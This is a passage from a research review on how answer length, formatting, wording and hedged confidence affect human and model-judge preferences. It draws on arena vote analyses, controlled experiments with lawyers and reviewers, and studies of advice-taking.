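Programmers may instead want an edit to change as little as possible. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of code changes without knowing which model had written them. The majority's judgments of which change was easier to review and which was more faithful agreed very strongly with a measure of which had less unnecessary editing. A response can be long and still change very little, as when it reprints a long function to alter one line. But models that make fewer unnecessary changes will often write shorter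 responses, which could explain what Arena saw. The developers were reviewing code for a study, though, and nobody has tested this explanation on the votes.

### What could explain the difference

The settings differ in who votes, whether the voter will use the text immediately, and how easily the voter can check it. The table lists these differences with the direction of the length preference in each setting. The entries on checking are inferred from the tasks, because none of the studies measured how much voters checked.

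| Setting | Voters | Use of the text | Checking | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Visitors with their own questions | Up to the voter | Depends on the question | Positive |
| Search | Visitors with their own questions | Up to the voter | Possible through cited pages | Positive, weaker for factual lookups |
| Code completions | Programmers at work | Goes straight into the file | Against the surrounding code | Positive |
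| Code edits | Programmers at work | Meant for the file | Against the original code | Possibly negative |

The completions row is the most informative because it shows no preference against length. It should show one if programmers disliked length in general, or if people disliked it whenever they were about to use a text, so neither explanation is enough on its own. If the preference for short edits is real, it more likely comes from the differences between editing and completing. An edit alters existing code, so the programmer has to review every change (the reading-cost account), and the instruction implies a limit on how much should change (the task-norm account). A longer completion may save typing.

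If raters have an ideal length, it must depend on the task. In the votes that Mittal and colleagues examined, the median edit was about five times as long as the median completion, and the median coding conversation about fifty times as long. If raters preferred longer responses only up to one fixed length, they could favor length in completions and disfavor it in edits, but they should then disfavor it even more in chat, where they favor it overall.

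The comparison between edits and completions also has weaknesses. Different people may use the two functions, and the analyses covered different sets of models. More importantly, one analysis measured length per model and the other per pair, so the two preferences might have the same sign if both analyses measured length the same way.

Search Arena offers a cleaner comparison, because its factual lookups and other requests come from the same site and period. But lookups are probably easier to check, and they also leave less to say. We would expect either difference to weaken the preference for length, and we can't separate their effects using the votes. The people who ask for facts may also differ from those who ask for analysis. Users chose their own tasks in all of these arenas, so the voter, the task and the use of the text vary together.

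Estimating a length coefficient from the existing pairwise edit votes would show whether the preference for length reverses. Finding the cause of a reversal would require an experiment in which the same programmers judged the same proposed edits twice, once in a chat window and once in a file they were about to use. If their preference changed, differences in voters or edits could not explain it.

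## Formatting and wording in arena votes, task by task

Bold text, tables and word choice may also win votes on one kind of request and lose them on another. The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, an arena the French Ministry of Culture runs with the government's digital directorate for the French-speaking general public. *compar:IA* (2026), the platform's own paper, reports more than 250,000 votes from the launch in October 2024 to February 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 decisive votes (those where the rater picked a winner) on conversations in French, and rated the 116 models with at least 100 votes each.

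### How the French study works

Users of Compar:IA can exchange several messages with both models before they vote, and can continue the conversation afterwards. They continued in 11.2% of cases, so measuring the whole conversation would have included text that voters had not seen when they voted. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore joined each model's messages up to the vote, left out any hidden reasoning, and measured the length, formatting and language of that text.

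They then fitted the style-control model with 13 features, each with its own coefficient. Five features describe formatting (bold phrases, headings, list items, emoji and code blocks), one is length, and seven describe language (three readability formulas, two measures of sentence length and two of vocabulary variety). The simpler measure of variety is the share of distinct words in the whole text, which falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. The other is the average share of distinct words within a sliding 50-word window. It is almost unrelated to length in these data, and "vocabulary variety" below refers to this measure.

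The next table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent. If the two models are equally rated, a 19% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54.3%.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With all 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
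| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to have more headings, lists and words, and the estimate for a feature tested alone includes the effects of the others. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, and caps extreme differences. These changes hardly affect the estimate for bold, which was +20.4% on those votes when only formatting was included.

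The length estimate (95% interval 5.7% to 10.6%) probably understates how much voters favoured longer answers. The joint model also includes the simpler measure of variety, which has a coefficient of −26.3%. Because that measure falls as answers get longer, part of any preference for length can appear as a dislike of variety across the whole text. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that these overlapping estimates have no simple interpretation.

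The estimate for vocabulary variety was more robust. It was +13.3% when the researchers left out capitalised words, a rough way of removing names, and +11.7% when they left out common function words. Voters may have liked varied wording or answers with more specific terms, and the latter would be a preference for content.

Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measures capability better.

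### Bold text and code blocks by task

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether these preferences depend on the task by sorting the opening prompts with keyword rules and fitting the five formatting features separately within each group. About a third of the prompts matched no rule, which left nine usable tasks. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks |
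|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Coding | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% |
| Lists and tables | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
| Summarising | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

Bold text has a positive estimate in eight of the nine tasks. Translation is the exception, which is plausible because a translation should reproduce the emphasis of the original without adding more. But its interval includes zero, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers divided the votes by subject matter instead, the estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subjects, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, though the intervals for three of the smaller subjects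 included zero.

Code blocks are a better candidate for a reversal, because the coding and writing estimates have opposite signs and both intervals exclude zero.

The researchers did not adjust these intervals for the number of tests. Nine tasks and five features give 45 estimates. If formatting had no effect, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance, and about one of those would be negative. In fact, 17 excluded zero, 16 of them positive and one negative. Chance can't explain that many positive results, but it could easily explain the negative one, which is the estimate for code blocks in writing.

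The unvalidated keyword rules add further doubt. Random sorting mistakes would usually shrink differences between tasks, but keyword rules make systematic mistakes. For instance, the large positive estimate for code blocks in translation might come from people who wanted the text inside a program or data file translated, or it might mean that users like a translation in a block they can copy.

### Conversation length, answer length and model quality

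The preference for bold text was much weaker among users who had sent more than one message before voting. In the regression with formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single message and 7.4% higher odds after more than one. In the joint regression, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The preferences for headings and code blocks were also weaker, though still positive, while the estimate for emoji rose from +2.4% to +6.0%. The differences for bold and headings remained significant in both regressions after a correction for multiple tests.

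Part of the fall in bold's estimated effect could come from how the researchers measured it. They counted bold phrases over all of a model's messages, so in a long conversation the same difference in count is spread over more text and voters may notice it less. But length also accumulates over a conversation, and its estimated effect fell only from +10.9% to +7.7%, a difference that was not significant. The more serious problem is that users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder questions or be dissatisfied with the first answers. Letting the effect of formatting vary by subject left the pattern almost unchanged, but Zilinskas and colleagues caution that this does not rule out an influence of topic or of anything they did not measure.

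Length shows an even larger contrast. The median answer had 691 tokens. Among answers at or below the median, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Between equally rated models, that difference in length corresponds to a 59% chance of winning in the shorter group and 52% in the longer group. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, as would the fact that 200 extra tokens double a 200-token answer but add only a fifth to a 1,000-token one. The preference did not turn negative among longer answers, but a split at the median would not reveal a downturn limited to the very longest.

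The link between lists and winning may depend on how good the competing models are. Each additional standard deviation of list items was associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning between models in the bottom tier of the ranking and 8.8% higher odds in the middle tier, but 5.4% lower odds in the top tier. Zilinskas and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these figures, and they formed the tiers from the same votes. Bold text was associated with higher odds of winning in all three tiers.

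### Tastes that vary with the prompt

Economists have a standard way to study products that differ in many respects at once, and Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, applied it to votes from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena. The votes date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. In this model, each answer has a value V to the voter:

V = taste for surface features × the answer's features + taste for capability × the model's benchmark scores + the model's unmeasured quality

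Random variation is then added to each value, and the voter picks the answer with the higher total or rejects both. That gives

P(A wins) = exp(V of A) / (1 + exp(V of A) + exp(V of B))

where the 1 in the denominator represents the option to reject both answers. Among voters with the same tastes who do pick a winner, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, with values in place of ratings.

The model differs from ordinary style control because tastes can vary:

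taste = average taste + shift due to the prompt + the user's personal deviation

To estimate the shift, Caoui converted every prompt into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A statistical procedure then compressed each list into three scores, chosen to predict which features voters would reward. This method needs no list of tasks, so it avoids the weakness of the French keyword rules. But it uses the same votes both to construct the scores and to estimate voters' tastes, which can exaggerate how much those tastes vary between prompts.

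The estimates below come from 85,257 contests. Length, bold and complexity are measured in standard deviations. The other features are either present or absent, and tone is compared with a neutral answer. The last column depends on the model's assumption that personal tastes form a bell curve.

| Feature | Average taste | Spread between users (standard deviation) | Implied share of users with the opposite taste |
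|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.694 | 1.098 | 26% |
| Contains a table | 0.207 | 0.852 | 40% |
| Bold text | 0.103 | 0.680 | 44% |
| Complex wording | 0.013 | 0.085 | 44% |
| Assertive tone | −0.044 | 0.300 | 44% |
| Tentative tone | −0.215 | 0.256 | 20% |

Voters' average preference for complex wording is close to zero because its direction changes with the prompt. Caoui measured complexity with the SMOG index, which uses the number of words with three or more syllables to estimate how many years of education a reader needs. Voters preferred complexity in mathematics and coding, but disliked it in most requests for practical guidance, such as how to set up software. The effects were small, with averages for the six topics ranging from −0.027 to 0.064. An answer one standard deviation more complex than an otherwise identical one would therefore win between 49% and 52% of the time. Long words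 in a mathematical answer may also be technical terms that the answer needs.

Voters' taste for tables varied more across topics. It averaged between 0.33 and 0.42 in both information seeking and practical guidance, and −0.108 in writing. An answer with a table would thus win roughly 58% to 60% of contests with an otherwise identical answer in the first two topics, and about 47% in writing. The taste for positive tone also changed direction, but on a smaller scale: voters generally favoured it but slightly disliked it in coding. For all these features, Caoui plots how the estimates vary from prompt to prompt but gives no intervals for the topic averages, so the evidence that tastes depend on the prompt is stronger than the evidence that any particular taste changes sign.

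Other preferences did not change direction. Voters favoured longer responses in every topic, and the average estimate for bold text was not negative in any topic. This agrees with the French results, in which bold had a negative estimate only for translation. Caoui's analysis can't be used to check that exception because it counts translation as writing.

Voters also tended to dislike tentative answers, whatever the topic. A tentative answer would win about 45% of contests against an otherwise identical neutral one. Voters slightly disliked assertive answers too. A language model sorted the answers by tone, and its definition of "tentative" covered both "This might help" and "I don't know", so some of the dislike may be for answers that failed to help. The estimate also didn't account for whether each answer was correct, so it can't show whether voters punished justified caution.

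The shares in the last column are less certain than the averages. The dataset has only about 1.5 contests per user or session, too few to reveal most individuals' tastes, so the shares depend heavily on the assumption that tastes follow a bell curve. Still, the 40% who would rather not have a table is close to the 42% that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena votes with a different model. For bold text, the spread between users is more than six times the average taste, so a sizeable minority probably dislikes it.

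### Earlier evidence from 2023 and 2024

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between tasks in the first arena votes. They divided about 5,200 single-message conversations, which Chatbot Arena had released in 2023, into ten scenarios, such as advice, code and creative writing, plus a group of unsafe requests. GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers in each pair on most of 29 properties, from "friendly" to "no severe errors", while a word count determined which answer was "lengthy". For each property, the researchers recorded only which answer had more of it, or that the two were equal. They then used a regression for each scenario to estimate how often an answer would win if it had more of one property and the same amount of all the others.

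Length was among the three properties people liked most in advice, communication, code and knowledge questions, and was never among the three they liked least. Friendliness was near the top in communication, which covers small talk and value judgments, and near the bottom in language-processing tasks such as summarising and extracting keywords. The low rank may reflect a weaker preference for friendliness rather than a dislike of it. An authoritative tone was among the top three for exam questions and functional writing such as emails and reports.

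Raters most consistently disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, a property that ranked in the bottom three in nine of the 11 groups. Such answers might say that the model has no internet access, and they often fail to do what the user asked, so this result should not be treated as a dislike of hedging. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests, where admitting a limit may be a refusal.

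Li, Zhou and colleagues also collected the preferences of 32 language models on the same pairs. Other properties being equal, an answer with fewer severe errors than its opponent would win 63% of the time with people and 76% with GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers conclude that people are less sensitive to errors. That may be true, but GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors, and its preferences will naturally match its own list of mistakes more closely than other raters' preferences do.

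In a small follow-up, the researchers told four models to write answers with the properties that people liked most or least, and two of the researchers judged the results on 80 requests. Asking for the favoured properties raised the models' win rates by at most 3.75 percentage points, while asking for the disliked ones lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. The instructions changed content as well as style, so the losses may partly reflect worse answers.

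*VibeCheck* (2024) reported a clearer change of direction, also in Chatbot Arena votes. Detailed explanations, humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning in writing tasks and with losing in science and mathematics. The result for emotion fits Caoui's finding on positive tone in coding. The result for detail is harder to reconcile with the preference for length that Caoui found in every topic, though an answer can be long without explaining much. All the comparisons were between Llama-3 and models from the GPT and Claude families, so a habit typical of Llama-3 could be associated with losing in mathematics only because Llama-3 made mistakes there.

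Preferences may differ between collections of votes as well as between tasks. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared general arena votes with two other sets of human judgments and found preferences of broadly similar strength, except that arena voters did not appear to favour polite answers as the other raters did. It also found that the two answers differed in how much bold or italic text they used in 60% of arena pairs, but in only 2% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested values. A study of PRISM could therefore provide almost no evidence of whether raters like or dislike bold text.

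### Which of these preferences reverse

A reversal is well supported if the estimates for two settings have opposite signs, both intervals exclude zero after correction for multiple testing, and the settings can be reliably told apart. None of the splits meets all three conditions. The table sorts them by how close they come.

| Feature | Change between settings | Classification | Main weakness |
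|---|---|---|---|
| Code blocks (Compar:IA) | Positive in coding, negative in writing | Suggestive reversal | One negative result among 45 estimates, from unchecked keyword rules |
| Tables (LMArena) | Positive in information seeking and guidance, negative in writing | Suggestive reversal | No intervals for topics |
| Complex wording (LMArena) | Positive in mathematics and coding, negative in most practical guidance | Suggestive reversal, small | No intervals for topics |
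| Positive or emotional tone (LMArena) | Positive in writing, negative in technical work | Suggestive reversal | Small effect in one study, few models in the other |
| Lists (Compar:IA) | Positive among weaker models, negative among the best | Suggestive reversal | No intervals, and tiers based on the same votes |
| Bold text (Compar:IA) | Positive in most tasks, negative in translation | Undecided | Interval for translation includes zero |
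| Bold text (Compar:IA) | Weaker after several messages | Attenuation | Users choose whether to continue |
| Length (Compar:IA) | Weaker among longer answers | Attenuation | The same number of extra words is a smaller proportional change |
| Length and tentative tone (LMArena) | Same direction in every topic | No reversal | Correctness of each answer not measured |

The features that may reverse between tasks mostly suit particular kinds of answer, as the task-norms account predicts. A table helps someone compare options but would look out of place in a personal letter, and a code block is useful for code but not for a poem. Bold text and extra length can serve almost any answer, and the evidence mostly points to preferences for them weakening between tasks rather than reversing. But this explanation came after the results, and it doesn't fit lists well, because their possible reversal depends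 on model quality rather than the task.

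## Experiments that change length or layout

Arena votes cannot show whether changing a feature would change the vote, so some researchers alter the feature themselves, though few have done this with human raters. In the two most informative studies, lawyers and academic reviewers judged longer texts more favourably. Evidence that people favour the shorter of two versions is scarce and open to other explanations.

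### Making the weaker legal draft the longer one

Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write drafts for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The instructions for each level varied in how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance they asked for. Practising lawyers compared the drafts in pairs and chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But the draft with the higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and excellent drafts were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. It is therefore unclear from these choices alone whether the lawyers were responding to quality or to length.

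In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again after the researchers had reversed which draft was longer. The excellent draft stayed the same. The model wrote a new version of the weaker draft, using the original instructions plus a target length:

target length = 2 × length of the excellent draft − length of the original weaker draft

If the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the new draft was 1,400. The researchers accepted a new draft only if it was within 5% of its target length and longer than the excellent one.

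| Excellent draft compared with | Judgments | Chosen before | Chosen after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate draft | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good draft | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both together | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The excellent draft was longer than its rival before the change and shorter afterwards, so the fall below 50% still reflects a preference for longer drafts. It is uncertain whether most lawyers would choose the longer, weaker draft. If the 300 judgments were independent, the interval around 43.7% would run from about 38% to 49%, but with only 12 lawyers the real uncertainty is probably greater.

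Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the excellent draft's original advantage went with length. L stands for that part and Q for everything else:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Q, and adding them removes L:

L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

The original advantage was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it. Under the model, the excellent draft would have won 57% of the time if both drafts had been equally long.

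This calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent draft as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. Even if both hold, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, so length's share could be anywhere between about 44% and 94%. The intervals also don't account for the likely similarity between judgments on the same legal task.

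The assumption that nothing else changed is doubtful. A typical intermediate draft was half as long as the excellent one, so its replacement had to be about three times as long as the original. A model filling that much space may add useful analysis or repeat itself. If the new drafts were better than the old ones, the calculation counts the improvement as an effect of length. For example, if the improvement alone took 5 points from the excellent draft, L would be 10.8 points and Q 9.5. If the new drafts were worse, L would be larger than 13.3. Because all 300 repeat judgments used new drafts, the follow-up also can't show how many choices would have changed if the lawyers had seen the same pairs again.

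In the original comparisons, the size of the difference in length did not predict the lawyers' choices. They chose the draft with the higher intended quality 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest (up to 337 words), 67.1% and 70.7% in the next two quarters of the data, and 65.7% when it was largest (962 words or more). Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may respond more to which draft is longer than to how much longer it is. Another possibility is that the extra words in the longest drafts added little worth reading. Either way, a correction that deducts a fixed amount for every extra word would fit these choices poorly.

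### Padding without new content

In a trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025, *Peer reviews of peer reviews*) came closer to changing length alone. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to the conference and lengthened each by hand, taking care not to improve it. They turned section headings into opening sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words.

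They then randomly assigned 458 people to rate either the original or the padded version of one of these reviews. All had served at the conference as reviewers or as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, but none had handled the paper being reviewed. On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If one person rated the padded version and another rated the original, the padded one would get the higher score 64% of the time, with ties split evenly (95% interval 60% to 69%). Among meta-reviewers alone, the figure was 61% (52% to 71%).

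The evaluators also rated each review on four criteria. Padding had its largest effect on coverage, where the longer version would win 71% of the time, and its smallest on understanding of the paper, at 57%. This fits the signalling account, in which raters take length as a sign of thoroughness. The result also comes much closer to proving an error of judgment than anything in the arena votes, because the researchers designed the extra text to be useless. However, a copied abstract could have made a thin summary more complete, even without any new thought from the reviewer.

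Under two other accounts, filler should lower a text's score, either because it takes effort to read or because readers average weak material with strong. Neither effect was large enough to outweigh the benefit of length. The evaluators may have skimmed, so the padding took little effort to read. They were unpaid volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, and Goldberg and colleagues note that people might try harder if the ratings mattered. The trial therefore shows that padding can raise the scores qualified readers give when little is at stake, but not that it would do so if the same readers had to act on what they read.

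### Longer explanations and readers' accuracy

Other experiments measure how length affects readers' beliefs. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the experiments that changed the explanations, 179 people saw versions of three lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they had little to rely on except the explanation. The experiments did not measure which explanation people preferred, but someone who thinks the longer one is more likely to be right has a reason to choose it.

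A smaller experiment suggests that accuracy may not rise or fall steadily with length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. By their model's estimate, participants rejected a wrong answer 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. Accuracy on correct answers was between 71% and 81% at every length.

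The pattern would fit a trade-off in which short answers give raters too little reasoning to check and long ones give them too much to read, but the evidence for it is weak. Each question came with only one answer, so the seven wrong answers covered just a few questions at each length. The medium-length ones may have contained errors that were easier to spot. All the answers were also short for an arena, at 42 to 150 words.

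Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred more help from an AI system but scored better on a test after a moderate amount. If length works the same way, raters could consistently favour answers longer than the ones that serve them best.

### Markdown against prose

Layout is easier to change than length because the words can stay almost the same. *Judging the Judges* compared answers in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, with plain prose that had the same content. In a small human test, two annotators, the paper's author and a volunteer, read 30 pairs with the formatting displayed and the two versions in random order. They chose the version they would prefer to read and use. The author excluded responses from a third annotator, who chose the first answer in every pair.

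The two annotators chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, one 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, while two people choosing at random at the same rates would agree on 50%. The annotators therefore showed almost no shared view of which answers benefit from formatting.

The model judges saw the same 30 pairs, and most had a much stronger preference.

| Rater | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
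|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

The last column matters most for Llama, which called about a quarter of the pairs ties but chose markdown in almost all the rest. Without ties, GPT-4o's share matches that of the two annotators.

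*Judging the Judges* concludes that the other four judges' strong preference is a bias, because people do not share it. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people is 40 points, too large to be explained by the choice of pairs. But the human figure of 57% comes from two people, one of whom designed the study. The paper gives it a margin of about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 44%, a mild preference for prose, to 70%, a clear preference for markdown. Even this range is a poor guide to what other readers would choose. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 57% from an even split would require about 400 independent verdicts. The sample is also too small to show whether people's preferences differ between, say, technical questions and creative writing.

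### Experiments that favour the shorter or plainer text

Very few experiments seem to have changed only the length of a text and found that people prefer the shorter version. When Hu and colleagues pasted three copies of an answer together, the result usually lost, but the rater was GPT-4. Law professors preferred the shorter CVs in Weaver and Garcia's experiment, but the longer ones added weaker content, not just more words. The evidence that people's preference for length reverses between tasks is therefore mostly observational, such as the votes on code edits.

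The closest experimental candidate comes from education. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), 84 trainee teachers in Germany rated essays that secondary-school students had written in English as a foreign language. Each trainee rated nine essays on a scale from 0 to 5, with one essay for every combination of three lengths and three scores from professional raters. Short essays had up to 261 words and long ones at least 319. If length made no difference, the ratings in each row below would be about equal.

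| Professional score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All essays | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees rated shorter essays higher overall, mainly because they marked down long essays of low quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that language teachers may think of good writing as avoiding mistakes, and longer texts usually contain more mistakes. They had expected the opposite because the two earlier studies they found of teachers' overall judgments had both reported higher grades for longer texts.

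However, the researchers selected existing essays rather than lengthening or shortening them. Each cell of the table rests on five essays, and the researchers had only 15 long essays with a score of 2 to choose from. The professional scores may also reward length. In a separate analysis, adding length to measures of the students' English proficiency and background raised the explained share of the variation in those scores from 38% to 62%. If professionals give long essays a bonus of half a point, a long essay with a score of 2 deserves only 1.5, and a trainee who ignored length would rate it below a short essay with the same score. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained professionals. The experiment shows that the two groups weigh length differently, but not which group is biased.

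Evidence for plainer wording is stronger. In a study of contracts by Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson, lawyers preferred plain English to traditional legal language, according to MIT. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that 105 American attorneys found the traditional versions harder to understand. Another group judged the plain versions to be of higher quality, more likely to get a client's signature and no less enforceable. However, Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* calls the study misleading because of flaws in its design.

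These results do not conflict with the lawyers' choices in JudgmentBench, since a lawyer can want a thorough document in simple words. They are also not limited to law. *From complexity to clarity* summarises laboratory and field research in which people generally preferred common words to complex synonyms, such as "job" to "occupation", unless they had a goal that called for something else. The preference could therefore reverse in technical work, where a longer word may be more precise. Caoui's estimates for mathematics and coding suggest such a reversal, but they too come from votes.

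## Experiments on hedged and confident human advisers

The tentative answers that arena voters disliked in Caoui's analysis ranged from mild hedges to admissions of ignorance. Psychologists who study advice have tested such wordings separately, mostly with human advisers. They have also varied who gives the advice and compared listeners with different prior beliefs. Their results are harder to interpret than those on padding or bold text, because a hedge changes the claim. "The Cubs will win" is a stronger statement than "The Cubs have a 57% chance", and someone who prefers one of them may be judging its content. In this section, a positive direction means that stating uncertainty improved the outcome, and a negative direction means that it worsened it.

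### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as evidence of knowledge, which makes it a case of the signalling account. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace it to a theoretical model in which Thomas and McFadyen assume that speakers express more confidence when they have better information, and that listeners give more weight to confident speakers. Together, these habits let people act on the best available information without explaining it. In one example, Ava has heard from her sister that one of two restaurants is much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ben does well to defer to Ava's firmer preference, even if she gives no reason.

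The model applies only when speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know more than a customer, but gains from sounding sure, so the customer has little reason to trust the dealer's confidence.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic by having 56 students work in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. On the key trials, one partner had a composite picture that closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other had a picture that resembled none. Partners could talk but could not see each other's picture, and their pay depended on both partners' choices. In a pilot study, people working alone chose the intended face 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% with a poor one. In the experiment, the students with the good likeness were more confident and tended to persuade their partners.

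The effect was much larger in a second experiment with geometric shapes. In a third, it was similar whether partners met in person or sent instant messages, which suggests it depends mainly on words rather than tone of voice or facial expression. Better-informed partners also tended to suggest an answer first, so speaking first may have been persuasive in itself.

Deferring to the confident partner was sensible in these experiments because confidence reflected better evidence, but it can be a mistake elsewhere. In earlier research that Pulford and colleagues review, people choosing stocks preferred overconfident advisers, and groups gave too much weight to their most confident member even when that member was wrong. Feedback that exposed advisers' overconfidence could make them less persuasive. If listeners use this heuristic, hedging should therefore usually hurt an adviser, but less when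 listeners have another way to judge accuracy.

### What the uncertainty is about

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to test whether people who prefer confident advisers also dislike uncertain advice. In the first six, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Each game's advice came from a different person and was always good, because it was based on betting markets. In most of these studies, the researchers separately varied how confident the adviser sounded and how certain the advice was. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

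An economist's commentary, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results for most of the wordings below.

| Wording | Compared with | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure but ..." | The same advice without these words | Lower |
| "I am very confident that ..." | The same advice without these words | Higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | "The Chicago Cubs will win" | Higher |
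| "There is about a 57% chance ..." | "The Chicago Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that ..." | A definite prediction | No difference |
| One team is "more likely" to win | A definite prediction | Not lower |
| A team "will probably win" | A definite prediction | Lower |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points | A definite prediction | Not lower |

Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from sounding confident but not from false certainty. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but the distinction between an unsure adviser and an uncertain event does not explain every row. "Probably" describes the game and still lowered ratings, whereas "I am X% confident" describes the adviser and did not. People may take a number as a sign that someone has worked out the odds. That would explain both results, but not why "more likely", which also contains no number, did not lower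 ratings. Mentioning oneself may also matter. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports that people find even a claim of certainty less credible when the speaker presents it as a personal state.

A simple count of hedges is a poor measure because it combines wordings with opposite effects, such as "I am not sure", "probably" and "57% chance". A preference for the percentage is also not necessarily a surface bias. If a team has a 57% chance of winning, "will win" overstates the case, and a listener who knows how unpredictable baseball is has good reason to find the percentage more credible.

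Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, also tested whether people act on uncertain advice, in 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. People made a forecast and then saw an adviser's best guess. In most of the studies, they chose which of the two to submit for a possible cash bonus. Some participants also saw a confidence interval around the adviser's guess, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total, with 45 as the best guess. The best guess was the same with or without the interval.

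In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, and the difference was significant in seven. The difference was usually small, about three percentage points in the sports studies. The adviser was a statistical model in ten studies, but the two with human advisers had similar results. In one, the share of choices that followed the adviser rose from 31.1% to 35.4%. In the other, it rose from 34.8% to 40.6% with a 75% interval and to 40.8% with a wider 95% interval. The width of the interval made almost no difference, which suggests that people cared more that the adviser acknowledged uncertainty than how much uncertainty there was.

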